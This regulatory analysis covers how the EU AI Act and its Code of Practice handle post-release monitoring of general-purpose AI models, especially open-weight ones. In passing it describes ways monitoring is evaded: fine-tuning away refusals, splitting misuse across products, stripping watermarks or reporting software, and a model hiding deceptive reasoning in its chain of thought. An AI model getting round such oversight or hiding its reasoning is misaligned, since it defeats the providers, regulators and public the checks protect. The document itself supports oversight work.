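# Monitoring general-purpose AI models after release: the EU Code of Practice dispute and open-weight models

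## What the AI Act requires after release, and what open-source models are exempt from

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Companies that release the most capable of these models must assess and reduce the risks the models create, including risks from how other people use them. In 2024 and 2025, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to turn those duties into concrete steps. Participants disagreed about how closely a company must monitor a model after release.

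The same article of the AI Act applies whether people use a model through the company's servers or download its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and run them on their own machines. Suppose that, months after a model's release, a stranger uses it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The attacker is responsible, but a regulator will also want to know whether the company should have been looking for such misuse. The company would have received every request if the attacker used its servers, but none if the attacker ran the downloaded weights on a private machine.

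### Which models and which companies the rules cover

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy. A model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will follow them when enforcing the Act.

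Stricter rules apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances.

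Under Article 51, a model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary GPAI model. The criteria for designation include the number of users, according to an earlier set of answers from the Commission. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in the tier. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because in the Commission's view a well-protected model still poses systemic risks, which its provider must continue to assess.

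The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in MLex, a regulatory news service, that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the threshold stays the same, the duties described below will apply to many more companies than the handful at the frontier.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers can be based outside the EU and can offer the model for free. Uploading a model to another firm's online repository does not make that firm the provider. However, the model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for users of the model repository Hugging Face, interprets this as excluding most hobbyists but calls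 the exact boundary an open question. The Act does not apply to models used only for scientific research.

### The duties in Article 55 and the missing words

Article 55(1) puts four duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, a provider must

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm);
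- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, the placing on the market or the use of the model;
- (c) keep track of, document and report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Points (b) and (c) are hard to carry out without some post-market monitoring, although none of the four points uses that term. A provider that knows nothing about how people use its model can only guess at the risks that stem from use, and it can't keep track of incidents it never hears about. Under the Commission's guidelines, a serious incident is one in which the model leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of the kinds in the Act's definition for AI systems, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly"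 matters for the hospital case, where a human attacker, rather than the model, directly causes the damage.

Recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, does list "implementing post-market monitoring" as one of several ways a provider should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" (European Commission, *Recital 114*). Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, risk assessment should also continue throughout a model's lifecycle, which runs from the start of the main training run through its time on the market and in use.

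Article 72 expressly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Providers must have a documented monitoring system and a written plan, and must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is for providers to learn from experience and correct faults in time. The Act's definition of a post-market monitoring system, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, likewise covers providers of AI systems but not providers of models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

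Even that express duty has little to cover yet, because the monitoring serves to check compliance with the Act's core high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Article 72 is in another chapter, and the postponement does not name it. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027.

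A company that wants to do little monitoring can therefore argue that the legislators wrote a monitoring duty for high-risk systems but chose not to put one in Article 55. The counterargument is that Article 55 covers risks from use, which change after release, and that recital 114 explicitly mentions monitoring. The counterargument seems stronger on whether a provider must monitor at all. It is much less clear how the provider must do so, because the recital mentions monitoring only as an example, without setting a method or a minimum effort.

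Even this much is absent below the systemic-risk tier. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) sees a potential gap when a serious incident occurs in a product built on an ordinary GPAI model, because the model's provider has only limited obligations to help reduce risks after release. One such obligation is in Article 25(4), which requires the supplier of a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that provider needs. The paragraph exempts free and open-source components other than GPAI models. It is hard to see how a supplier would reach a written agreement with someone who has simply downloaded the weights.

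### What the open-source exemptions remove

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. To count as free and open-source under the Act, a model must also have a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and information on its architecture and use must be public. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of such models from three duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

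| Duty | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Other GPAI model, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere, Article 54 | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
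| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Risk, incident and security duties, Article 55 | Does not arise | Does not arise | Applies |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties because publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already gives the public much of what the documentation would contain. Publishing weights reveals little about the training data or respect for copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain. Openness does not in itself lower a systemic risk, so the exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text in force since July 2026.

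The open-source exemptions don't affect monitoring, because the Act requires monitoring only for models in the systemic-risk tier, where the exemptions don't apply. Open-weight providers who wanted lighter monitoring had to argue for it from the meaning of Article 55 or from what is technically possible.

Under the Commission's strict reading of the licence condition, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or imposes extra terms once a product has more than a set number of users. The Hugging Face guide therefore lists OLMo 2 as qualifying but not Meta's Llama 3-8B, although it can be downloaded. A licence may include narrow safety terms if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups, and a provider may verify who its users are.

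A model also does not qualify for the exemption if the provider requires payment, which the Commission defines broadly. Payment includes charging for commercial use while academic use is free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the provider's own site with advertisements. Selling optional services alongside a freely available model does not count. Requiring personal data in return for access does, unless the data is processed only for the model's security and without commercial gain. A provider that wanted to register downloaders to learn about them would have to meet those conditions to keep its exemption.

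### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider

Many people who download a model fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the altered version, and so responsible for it, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

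A modifier who meets the test with a systemic-risk model takes on the Article 55 duties, because the Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. The Commission says few modifications meet the test at present, and its *General FAQ* uses the phrase "exceptional circumstances". Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a small fraction of the compute figure in the test. Since that figure is indicative, the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider because the systemic risk had changed significantly. Unless it does, the original provider remains the only company with Article 55 duties for the model, even after others have altered it.

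### What a provider can see under each form of release

The guidelines list many ways of placing a model on the market, including an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers), a cloud service, a mobile app and a public download. Article 55 applies to all of them, but what the provider can observe varies greatly with the method.

A provider sees most when it runs both the model and the product, as with its own chatbot. It can then link each request and answer to an account, follow a conversation over weeks and close the account. It sees less when customers use the model through an API. Within the limits of its contracts and data-protection law, it can log the text that a customer's software sends and the text that the model returns, but it does not see the customer's product. A tutoring company with 100,000 pupils may look like a single account, and the provider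 may be unable to tell one pupil from another or know what the company's software does with an answer. The tutoring company knows its users but may know little about the model. If an attacker spreads a task over several such products, each provider and each customer sees only a piece that looks harmless.

When another company hosts the model, the traffic runs through that company's servers. The provider receives whatever data its contract entitles it to, which may be full records, monthly totals for billing or nothing. A provider that keeps its weights secret can at least require the host to report abuse as a condition of the deal. Once the weights are public, any company can host the model without negotiating with the provider.

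Downloaded weights send no usage data back to the provider. The provider can count downloads, examine the modified versions that people publish, and read research papers, forums, bug reports and the news, but these sources only cover public behaviour and miss anyone who runs a private copy offline. The provider also cannot recall the copies. Many developers of open-weight models also run an API for the same model. Its logs provide some evidence of ordinary use, but they are a poor guide to deliberate misuse because anyone with something to hide has good reason to use a private copy instead.

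### The Code of Practice and its timetable

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that supply details the articles leave open. Signing one is voluntary. Until a European harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but only compliance with such a standard brings a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission focuses its supervision of Signatories (the providers that have signed the Code) on whether they follow it, and may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. Other providers must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for instance by analysing the gaps between their practice and the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

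The Commission could originally use a formal act to give a code general validity within the EU. The amended Article 56(6) no longer includes this power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Code's monitoring requirements therefore bind only companies that sign it, though they also serve as a benchmark for companies that do not.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI providers, opened the drafting of the Code with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The independent chairs published a first draft on 14 November and a second on 19 December, both with a duty of "post-deployment monitoring", and a third on 11 March 2025. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July. The Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July, two weeks before the GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August. The Future of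 Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The monitoring duty is Measure 3.5 of the safety and security chapter.

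## The first two drafts and the arguments about monitoring released models

The drafters of the Code had to turn Article 55, which does not mention monitoring, into steps a company could carry out. They began with a broad duty and admitted that they did not know how part of it would work. Sub-Measure 11.4 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, would have committed every Signatory with a systemic-risk model to monitor it for systemic risks after release and use the findings in its risk assessment. The methods could vary with how the provider distributed the model and who its customers were. A provider that ran its own product on the model would monitor the model as part of that product.

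For open-weight models, the drafters suggested that providers check whether users complied with the licence, look for evidence of real-world use, and study scientific analyses of the model. The drafters wrote that a provider "may consider" these methods, so it was free to do something else.

Directly below, the drafters asked what methods existed, or could exist, for monitoring released open-weight models "without major side effects for the downstream users of these models". They gave no examples of side effects. One would be that users lose the freedom to run a model offline and change it without telling anyone. This would happen if a provider released weights only with software that reports back to it, or only to people who register and agree to inspections. Either method would yield some information, though a competent user could remove the reporting software.

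The drafters raised a similar problem under Sub-Measure 10.5, which required providers to test a model inside the kind of AI system people would use it in. They asked how a company could comply if it only publishes weights, or only sells its model to other businesses, since it may never build such a system.

### Logs, licences and targets in the second draft

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December 2024 and answered both questions, mostly through licences. Monitoring now had its own measure, 10.12. Signatories would sort risks into tiers defined in advance and would be required to monitor only for those in the highest tier.

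The drafters encouraged all providers, including open-source ones, to consider a long list of methods:

- anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults);
- support for community evaluations, public leaderboards and scientific studies of the model's effects;
- searches for the model in software repositories and known malware, and for new patterns of use on forums and social media;
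- investment in ways to trace AI agents built from the model, such as watermarks, fingerprinting and digital signatures.

Providers that served a closed model through an API were also encouraged, but not required, to use "lightweight telemetry (logging)" with safeguards for users' privacy.

The paragraph on licences used firmer wording. Signatories would commit to using and enforcing licences that required downstream companies and users to share key evidence about systemic risks while preserving privacy, though providers could let private individuals opt in instead. This commitment applied "especially" where the other methods were unavailable and the provider lacked information. Companies that had published their weights would therefore need it most, because they had the least contact with their users, and companies with full API logs could rely on it less.

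Measure 10.5 also relied on licences. A provider that did not build any AI system with its model would enforce licence terms requiring each licensee to test the model in a system like the one the licensee planned to use. The testing had to be as rigorous as the provider's own, with some allowance for the licensee's resources.

Measure 6.5 allowed signatories to stop assessing the risks of a model they had taken off the market. Providers of open-source models, however, would continue "to use appropriate post-deployment monitoring methods", with no end date.

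They also proposed three numerical targets for Measure 10.12, all of them preliminary:

| What the provider would measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Share of highest-tier risks covered by at least three forms of monitoring | 75% |
| Share of lower-tier risks covered by at least one form | 50% |
| Share of licensees reporting actionable evidence on highest-tier risks | 50% |

An open-weight provider could meet the first target without seeing any private conversations. If it had identified four risks in the highest tier, it could cover three of them with a reporting channel, a bug bounty and a search of public forums. The second target seems inconsistent with the text of the measure, which made monitoring of lower-tier risks optional.

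The third target is the hardest to defend. A provider with 40 business licensees would need 20 of them to report actionable evidence. If only five had found any, the provider would miss the target because its customers had had little trouble. For a model that people download anonymously, nobody can calculate the percentage. Everyone who accepts the licence is a licensee, but download counts don't show how many licensees there are, because one person may download the weights ten times and another may pass a single copy to a hundred colleagues. The draft lowered its targets for exploratory safety research and for sharing evaluation tools to zero for small companies and some open-source providers, but it made no such allowance in the monitoring targets.

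### A thin public record

Participants had several chances to object, but little time or space to do so. According to the European Commission, the consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions and the survey on that draft drew 354. A further survey covered the second draft. Participants had two weeks for the first draft and less than four, over Christmas, for the second. The first-draft form, which ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published with its answers, gave respondents 500 characters to explain their rating of Sub-Measure 11.4. Participants also commented only on the parts that their own working group handled. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reflects this restriction, because the association belonged to the group on transparency and copyright, and other groups handled monitoring.

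Much of the public material on monitoring comes from industry critics. It includes two papers on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, whose texts do not name the companies behind them. Civil society groups also published detailed comments, but mostly about which risks the Code should list. The case for monitoring therefore has to come largely from the Act and the drafts themselves.

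### Whether a provider can monitor weights it has given away

A group of GPAI providers argued in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* that companies that do not deploy their own models "have no way of engaging in ongoing monitoring" once a model is retired, and that this was even harder for open source.

The providers' objection is too strong as a general claim. Anyone can search a malware database for a model's name or read the forums where people exchange modified versions, and a retired model leaves as many public traces as a current one. The drafters also said they did not want to prescribe a "fixed, inflexible and potentially inappropriate single technique". The objection does hold for private copies run offline, which most methods on the drafters' list would miss. The tracing techniques might help find these copies, but the drafters listed them as something to invest in,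 which suggests they did not consider the techniques ready.

ACT also commented on Sub-Measure 11.4 but left the drafters' question about methods blank. Asked about open-source models in general, it conceded that open approaches "may not be able to prevent malfeasance as effectively" and recommended scaling risk management to the harm. It also wanted risk assessment after release to cover only harms reasonably related to a model's intended uses. That would exclude most deliberate misuse, such as attacks on hospitals, because providers do not intend their models for it. The Act's definition of systemic risk extends beyond intended uses to reasonably foreseeable harm.

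### Licences that collide with open source

The providers' *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* made a stronger case against Measure 10.5. It argued that a licence obliging every user to test the model "contradicts open-source principles and would be impossible to comply with".

In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe, a Brussels digital-rights organisation, objected to a different provision, on acceptable use policies. It explained that most open-source licences do not restrict how people use the software, and that the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow them to. This freedom also makes it easy to combine components from different projects, because their licences do not contain conflicting restrictions. The drafters' first suggestion for open weights was to check whether users keep to the licence, so it would often find nothing, since a user can hardly breach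 a licence that permits every use.

Some developers release open-weight models under restrictive licences. CDT Europe described "Responsible AI Licenses", which prohibit certain harmful uses and give the provider grounds to ask platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take down offending models. It said policymakers had not yet debated the choice between restrictive and permissive licences. Providers of systemic-risk models would not lose any exemption under the AI Act by using a restrictive licence, because these models do not qualify for the open-source exemptions. However, the licence would burden people who build on the model and hurt the provider's standing among open-source developers.

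Even if a provider accepts that drawback, in practice it cannot enforce a reporting clause against someone whose name it does not know, and the users it most needs to hear about are the least likely to comply.

The providers called enforcement against business customers "both burdensome and impractical" and an infringement of contractual freedom. But a company that licenses its model to 40 firms knows who they are and already negotiates with them, so requiring them by contract to report serious misuse looks feasible. Requiring all 40 to repeat the provider's own safety tests to the same standard would be much more demanding.

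### Confidentiality and surveillance

For models behind an API, the technical problem largely disappears, and the objections concern customers' data. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, for example, sends names and diagnoses in its requests, and may have bought the service on the condition that the developer never sees them. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the providers pointed out that developers often cannot access their business customers' data directly, and asked the drafters to delete the reference to logging. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper, adds that monitoring could conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers around the world.

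Each paper offers an alternative. The providers suggested tools for scanning on the customer's side, so the hospital would run the software itself and could keep the text on its own servers. According to the second paper, it "would suffice" for providers to receive and investigate reports from the companies that build or use AI systems, and to act on them where appropriate.

Both would spare honest customers much intrusion, but they depend on customers being honest and attentive. A fraudster who opens an API account will not scan their own requests or report themselves. Customers may also miss an attack spread over several products. It seems reasonable to trust a hospital to do its own scanning and to watch new or anonymous accounts more closely. The second draft allowed this, since logging was only a suggestion.

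The providers also asked the drafters to state that the Code did not introduce general monitoring, in line with Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article says intermediary services, such as hosting companies, cannot be placed under a general obligation to monitor what their users transmit or store. A company whose model writes the answers is not obviously an intermediary, so the article may not apply directly. The concern about monitoring users still applies, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on a platform.

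Concerned about free expression, CDT Europe asked the drafters to favour safeguards that rely on "behavioral analysis" instead of reading content, which would be less intrusive. A provider could, for instance, look into an account that suddenly sends thousands of near-identical requests at night before reading any of them. Such analysis would catch automated abuse more easily than a single well-phrased question about a pathogen.

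### Cost to small developers

ACT warned that small and medium-sized companies would struggle with the risk assessment measures, including monitoring, because of the high cost of complying with EU rules. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft, made a related point about the systemic-risk rules as a whole, though it did not specifically address monitoring. The drafters expected these rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this because small, focused teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems from open components.

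The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, took the opposite view of the same draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that counted about 25 models covered by the rules at the time. Marcus argued that testing, monitoring and transparency require only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train any of them. The statement includes no calculation, but the reasoning is plausible, because a company that can pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run can usually afford a few people to read incident reports and forums.

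A small team that builds on someone else's model also usually uses too little compute to count as a provider. Hugging Face's argument about numbers is stronger, since tens of models are now expected to cross the threshold, but that growth does not make the companies behind them small. The cost argument seems strongest against the second draft's targets and licence enforcement, where the work grows with every licensee, and weakest against methods such as a reporting channel.

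### How much risk a released model adds

Some critics doubted that released models posed many risks worth monitoring. CDT Europe argued that little clear evidence showed current or imminent models significantly increasing the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm beyond what existing technology already allowed. It thought that money spent on such risks would be better spent on documented harms such as discrimination, and that small open-source projects in particular could not afford to address both. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) likewise described some of the listed risks as remote and speculative.

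CDT Europe relied on two reviews from February and July 2024, and models have become far more capable since. A finding of low added risk can become outdated, and monitoring is one way to notice when that happens. The two organisations' own priorities are also a reason to examine models after release. Hugging Face expected most systemic harm to come from careless commercial deployment on an enormous scale, which a provider cannot observe until someone deploys the model.

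Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to do most of this work, with developers supplying information and technical expertise. This arrangement suits open-weight models fairly well, because outsiders can study the model itself and the developer cannot observe the copies any better than they can. It is less suitable for API models because the provider holds the logs.

### Whether tests before release are enough

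A provider tests a model before release with the tools and attack methods known at the time, but users later connect it to new software, retrain it or find ways around its safeguards. This is the basic reason for monitoring. The second draft reflects it and would have signatories repeat their risk assessment at least every six months, taking account of incidents and monitoring results.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, recommended narrowing the task instead in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, their comment on the first draft. They argued that the Code should cover only systemic risks that developers can measure before deployment, judged by how much a model adds to the risk from models already available. Otherwise, they feared, the first company to release a new kind of model would have to take every precaution against vague harms to "society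 as a whole". Competitors with similar models could then do less, arguing that nothing had gone wrong, even if the first company's precautions had prevented the harm.

Strict tests can replace some monitoring. Under the second draft, evaluators would try to match what a realistic attacker could achieve, for example by fine-tuning the model or disabling its safeguards. This is the right test for open-weight models, since users can do the same. But while it shows what a model can do, it provides little evidence about how often people do it or which tools will exist in a year.

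Commenters also disagreed about what developers can measure in advance. Brundage and Ball listed persuasion and manipulation among the measurable risks, whereas Hugging Face considered them too dependent on context to evaluate meaningfully at the level of the model. Even Brundage and Ball wanted companies to update their safety frameworks with insights from real-world experience, which requires some way of gathering those insights.

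Other organisations supported monitoring in more general terms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for "comprehensive monitoring and privacy compliance frameworks" in its recommendations on the first draft. After the final Code came out, Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the inclusion of post-market monitoring and described information about a model's impact after deployment as crucial. Neither passage discusses the special difficulty of monitoring open-weight models.

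### Whether Article 55 reaches that far

Several critics argued that the drafters had gone beyond the law. In *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society of computer scientists, recommended confining the Code to the development and release of models, because many measures set expectations for the companies that deploy them. If the drafters could not separate development and release from deployment, the committee wanted them to extend the scope openly and bring more deployers into the working groups. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* adds that the legislators had discussed liability for downstream activities at length and rejected it. In the third round, Project DISCO, an industry commentary site, wrote that the draft still contained measures with "no legal basis in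 the AI Act".

The reply is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, and the European Commission's first draft repeated that wording among the Code's objectives. If the Code's obligations ended at release, that part of the article would have little effect. This supports a duty to gather information about use, but it does not obviously support a duty to make other companies run tests. The critics' reading of Measure 10.5 seems better on that point.

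### Weights that nobody can withdraw

When a provider retires a model offered only through its own API, people can no longer use it. Published weights remain in circulation, so misuse, and the need to know about it, can continue after retirement. This is presumably why the drafters singled out open-source providers in Measure 6.5.

A provider that cannot recall a model can still use what it learns from monitoring. It can warn likely victims, help security companies recognise the model's output, and reconsider before publishing the weights of a successor. The European Commission listed countermeasures and safety tools for other actors among the safety measures in the second draft, and these work without any control over the copies.

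The lack of an end date is harder to justify. A provider that releases a new open-weight model every year would have ten to monitor after a decade, most of them far less capable than models an attacker could download elsewhere. Brundage and Ball's comparison with models already available would provide a natural end point, since monitoring an old model adds little once equally capable ones are freely available from others.

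## The third draft and the final Code: what Measure 3.5 asks of providers

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, dropped the second draft's numerical targets and compulsory licence terms less than three months after they appeared. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the second draft. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, told participants not to expect targets in the final Code either. One of their drafting principles was that commitments may need adapting to the tools providers have "where model weights are freely released".

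The monitoring duty became Measure II.4.14, in the safety and security section by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025). A Signatory would monitor its model mainly to make sure that the model did not pose an unacceptable systemic risk, and could choose the organisational, contractual or technical methods that best suited how it released the model. The drafters explained that there was "no general requirement to use specific techniques, such as logging or licensing". They had removed the targets as inflexible and easy to game.

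Logging remained one of ten suggested methods, provided it was technically, legally and commercially feasible. Providers no longer had to write reporting duties into their licences, but they were to use best efforts to get information from licensees, downstream providers and users, especially if the other methods produced too little information.

Two further changes directly concerned open weights. The drafters dropped monitoring after a model's retirement, which they said "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models". They also let providers fully open-source a model instead of running a research programme for outside evaluators, but their definition of "fully open" included the training data and all the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, points out that many "open" releases leave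 these out. Few open-weight providers could therefore have used the option.

### What counts as appropriate monitoring

In Measure 3.5 of the final Code of 10 July 2025, Signatories commit to "appropriate post-market monitoring", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so inconvenience alone cannot justify a provider doing little. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

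The main purposes of monitoring are to provide information relevant to whether a risk has become unacceptable and to show whether the provider needs to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories also use best efforts to gather information to help forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far.

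To serve these purposes, the monitoring must

1. gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (such as the tools it can use) or effects;
2. take into account eleven example methods;
3. cover the model as part of any AI system that the Signatory itself provides or deploys.

The third requirement matters most to companies with their own chatbots. An open-weight provider that runs a chatbot must monitor it, but the requirement does not cover products that other companies build on the weights.

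Under the glossary, monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This is ambiguous for open weights, because other sites may still host copies after the provider takes down its download page. If the model then counts as retired, the duty ends while people can still get the model easily. Otherwise, the duty may never end. The first reading fits the drafters' decision to drop monitoring after retirement. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes its time in use, so Article 55 could still require more than the Code does.

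### Methods with and without access to traffic

The eleven methods differ in whether a provider needs to see what users send to the model and what it returns.

- **No access needed:** collecting user feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties; community evaluations and leaderboards; regular talks with affected groups; searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; support for scientific studies.
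- **Access needed:** privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis of inputs and outputs; monitoring aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought.
- **Possible either way:** collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow.

A company that only publishes weights can therefore use eight of the methods in full. It can also learn of some breaches from the news or public repositories, whereas an API provider can search its logs for them.

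The logging method includes watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output. These could help an open-weight provider recognise text or images from its model found online, but a user who controls the weights can often remove the watermark.

Only the method on hidden reasoning is explicitly limited to models whose weights are not public. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and some providers hide it from customers. If only the provider can read it, nobody else can check it for signs of problems such as deception. People who run downloaded weights can read it themselves.

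Signatories must consider the methods but do not have to use them. However, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and explain them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask why a company with full API logs never analysed them.

### Free access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires Signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its chains of thought if available. Evaluators must also get the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This could be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Evaluators can use this version to measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

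The provider must publish criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

Providers can give access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by making the weights public. Under the third draft, a provider choosing the last option also had to publish its training data and code, but the final Code drops that condition. Publishing the weights does not always fulfil the whole duty. If the provider keeps a helpful-only version to itself, evaluators do not get that version from the public weights, although they can often train the safeguards away themselves. Evaluators can also download a large model for free but must pay to run it, so a university laboratory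 without enough chips may learn more from a free API account. The measure requires "adequate" access, so the AI Office could expect more than public weights.

Signatories do not have to give this access for a risk on which their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, the reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The Signatory must also know the reference model well enough to judge it, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Signatory's own model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. It also must not have any known differences from the reference model that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

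A weaker version of a company's existing API model would often qualify if the company also offered it through an API. If the company published the weights instead, it would be harder for the model to qualify, even with identical test scores, because users could run it without the company's output filters. The exception removes only the duty to give evaluators access under Measure 3.5, so the provider must still monitor the model.

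### What a provider must do with its findings

Under Measure 7.6, a Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples of causes are a material change in how people use the model, access to additional tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving this model or a similar one. The Signatory must repeat the full risk assessment and should finish the update within a reasonable time.

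For its most capable models, a Signatory also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. An open-weight provider often could not use this exemption, even if the published weights were the same as before, because other people can connect those weights to new tools and the Code counts access to tools as an affordance.

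The provider uses the new assessment to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it compares the risk with criteria set in advance, mostly tiers defined by the model's capabilities. It must leave a safety margin for abilities that tests may have missed and for safeguards that users may disable. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. If necessary, the provider must also restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model".

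Withdrawing or recalling a model does little about weights people have already downloaded, since the provider can only stop offering them and ask hosting sites to do the same. Measure 4.2 also mentions changing the licence, which would normally affect only later downloads. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

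The drafters were aware that openly released weights are hard to recall. In the third draft, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues asked Signatories to plan how they would stop making a model available "if not openly released". Measure 4.2 in the final Code omits this qualification, although recalling weights is still just as hard.

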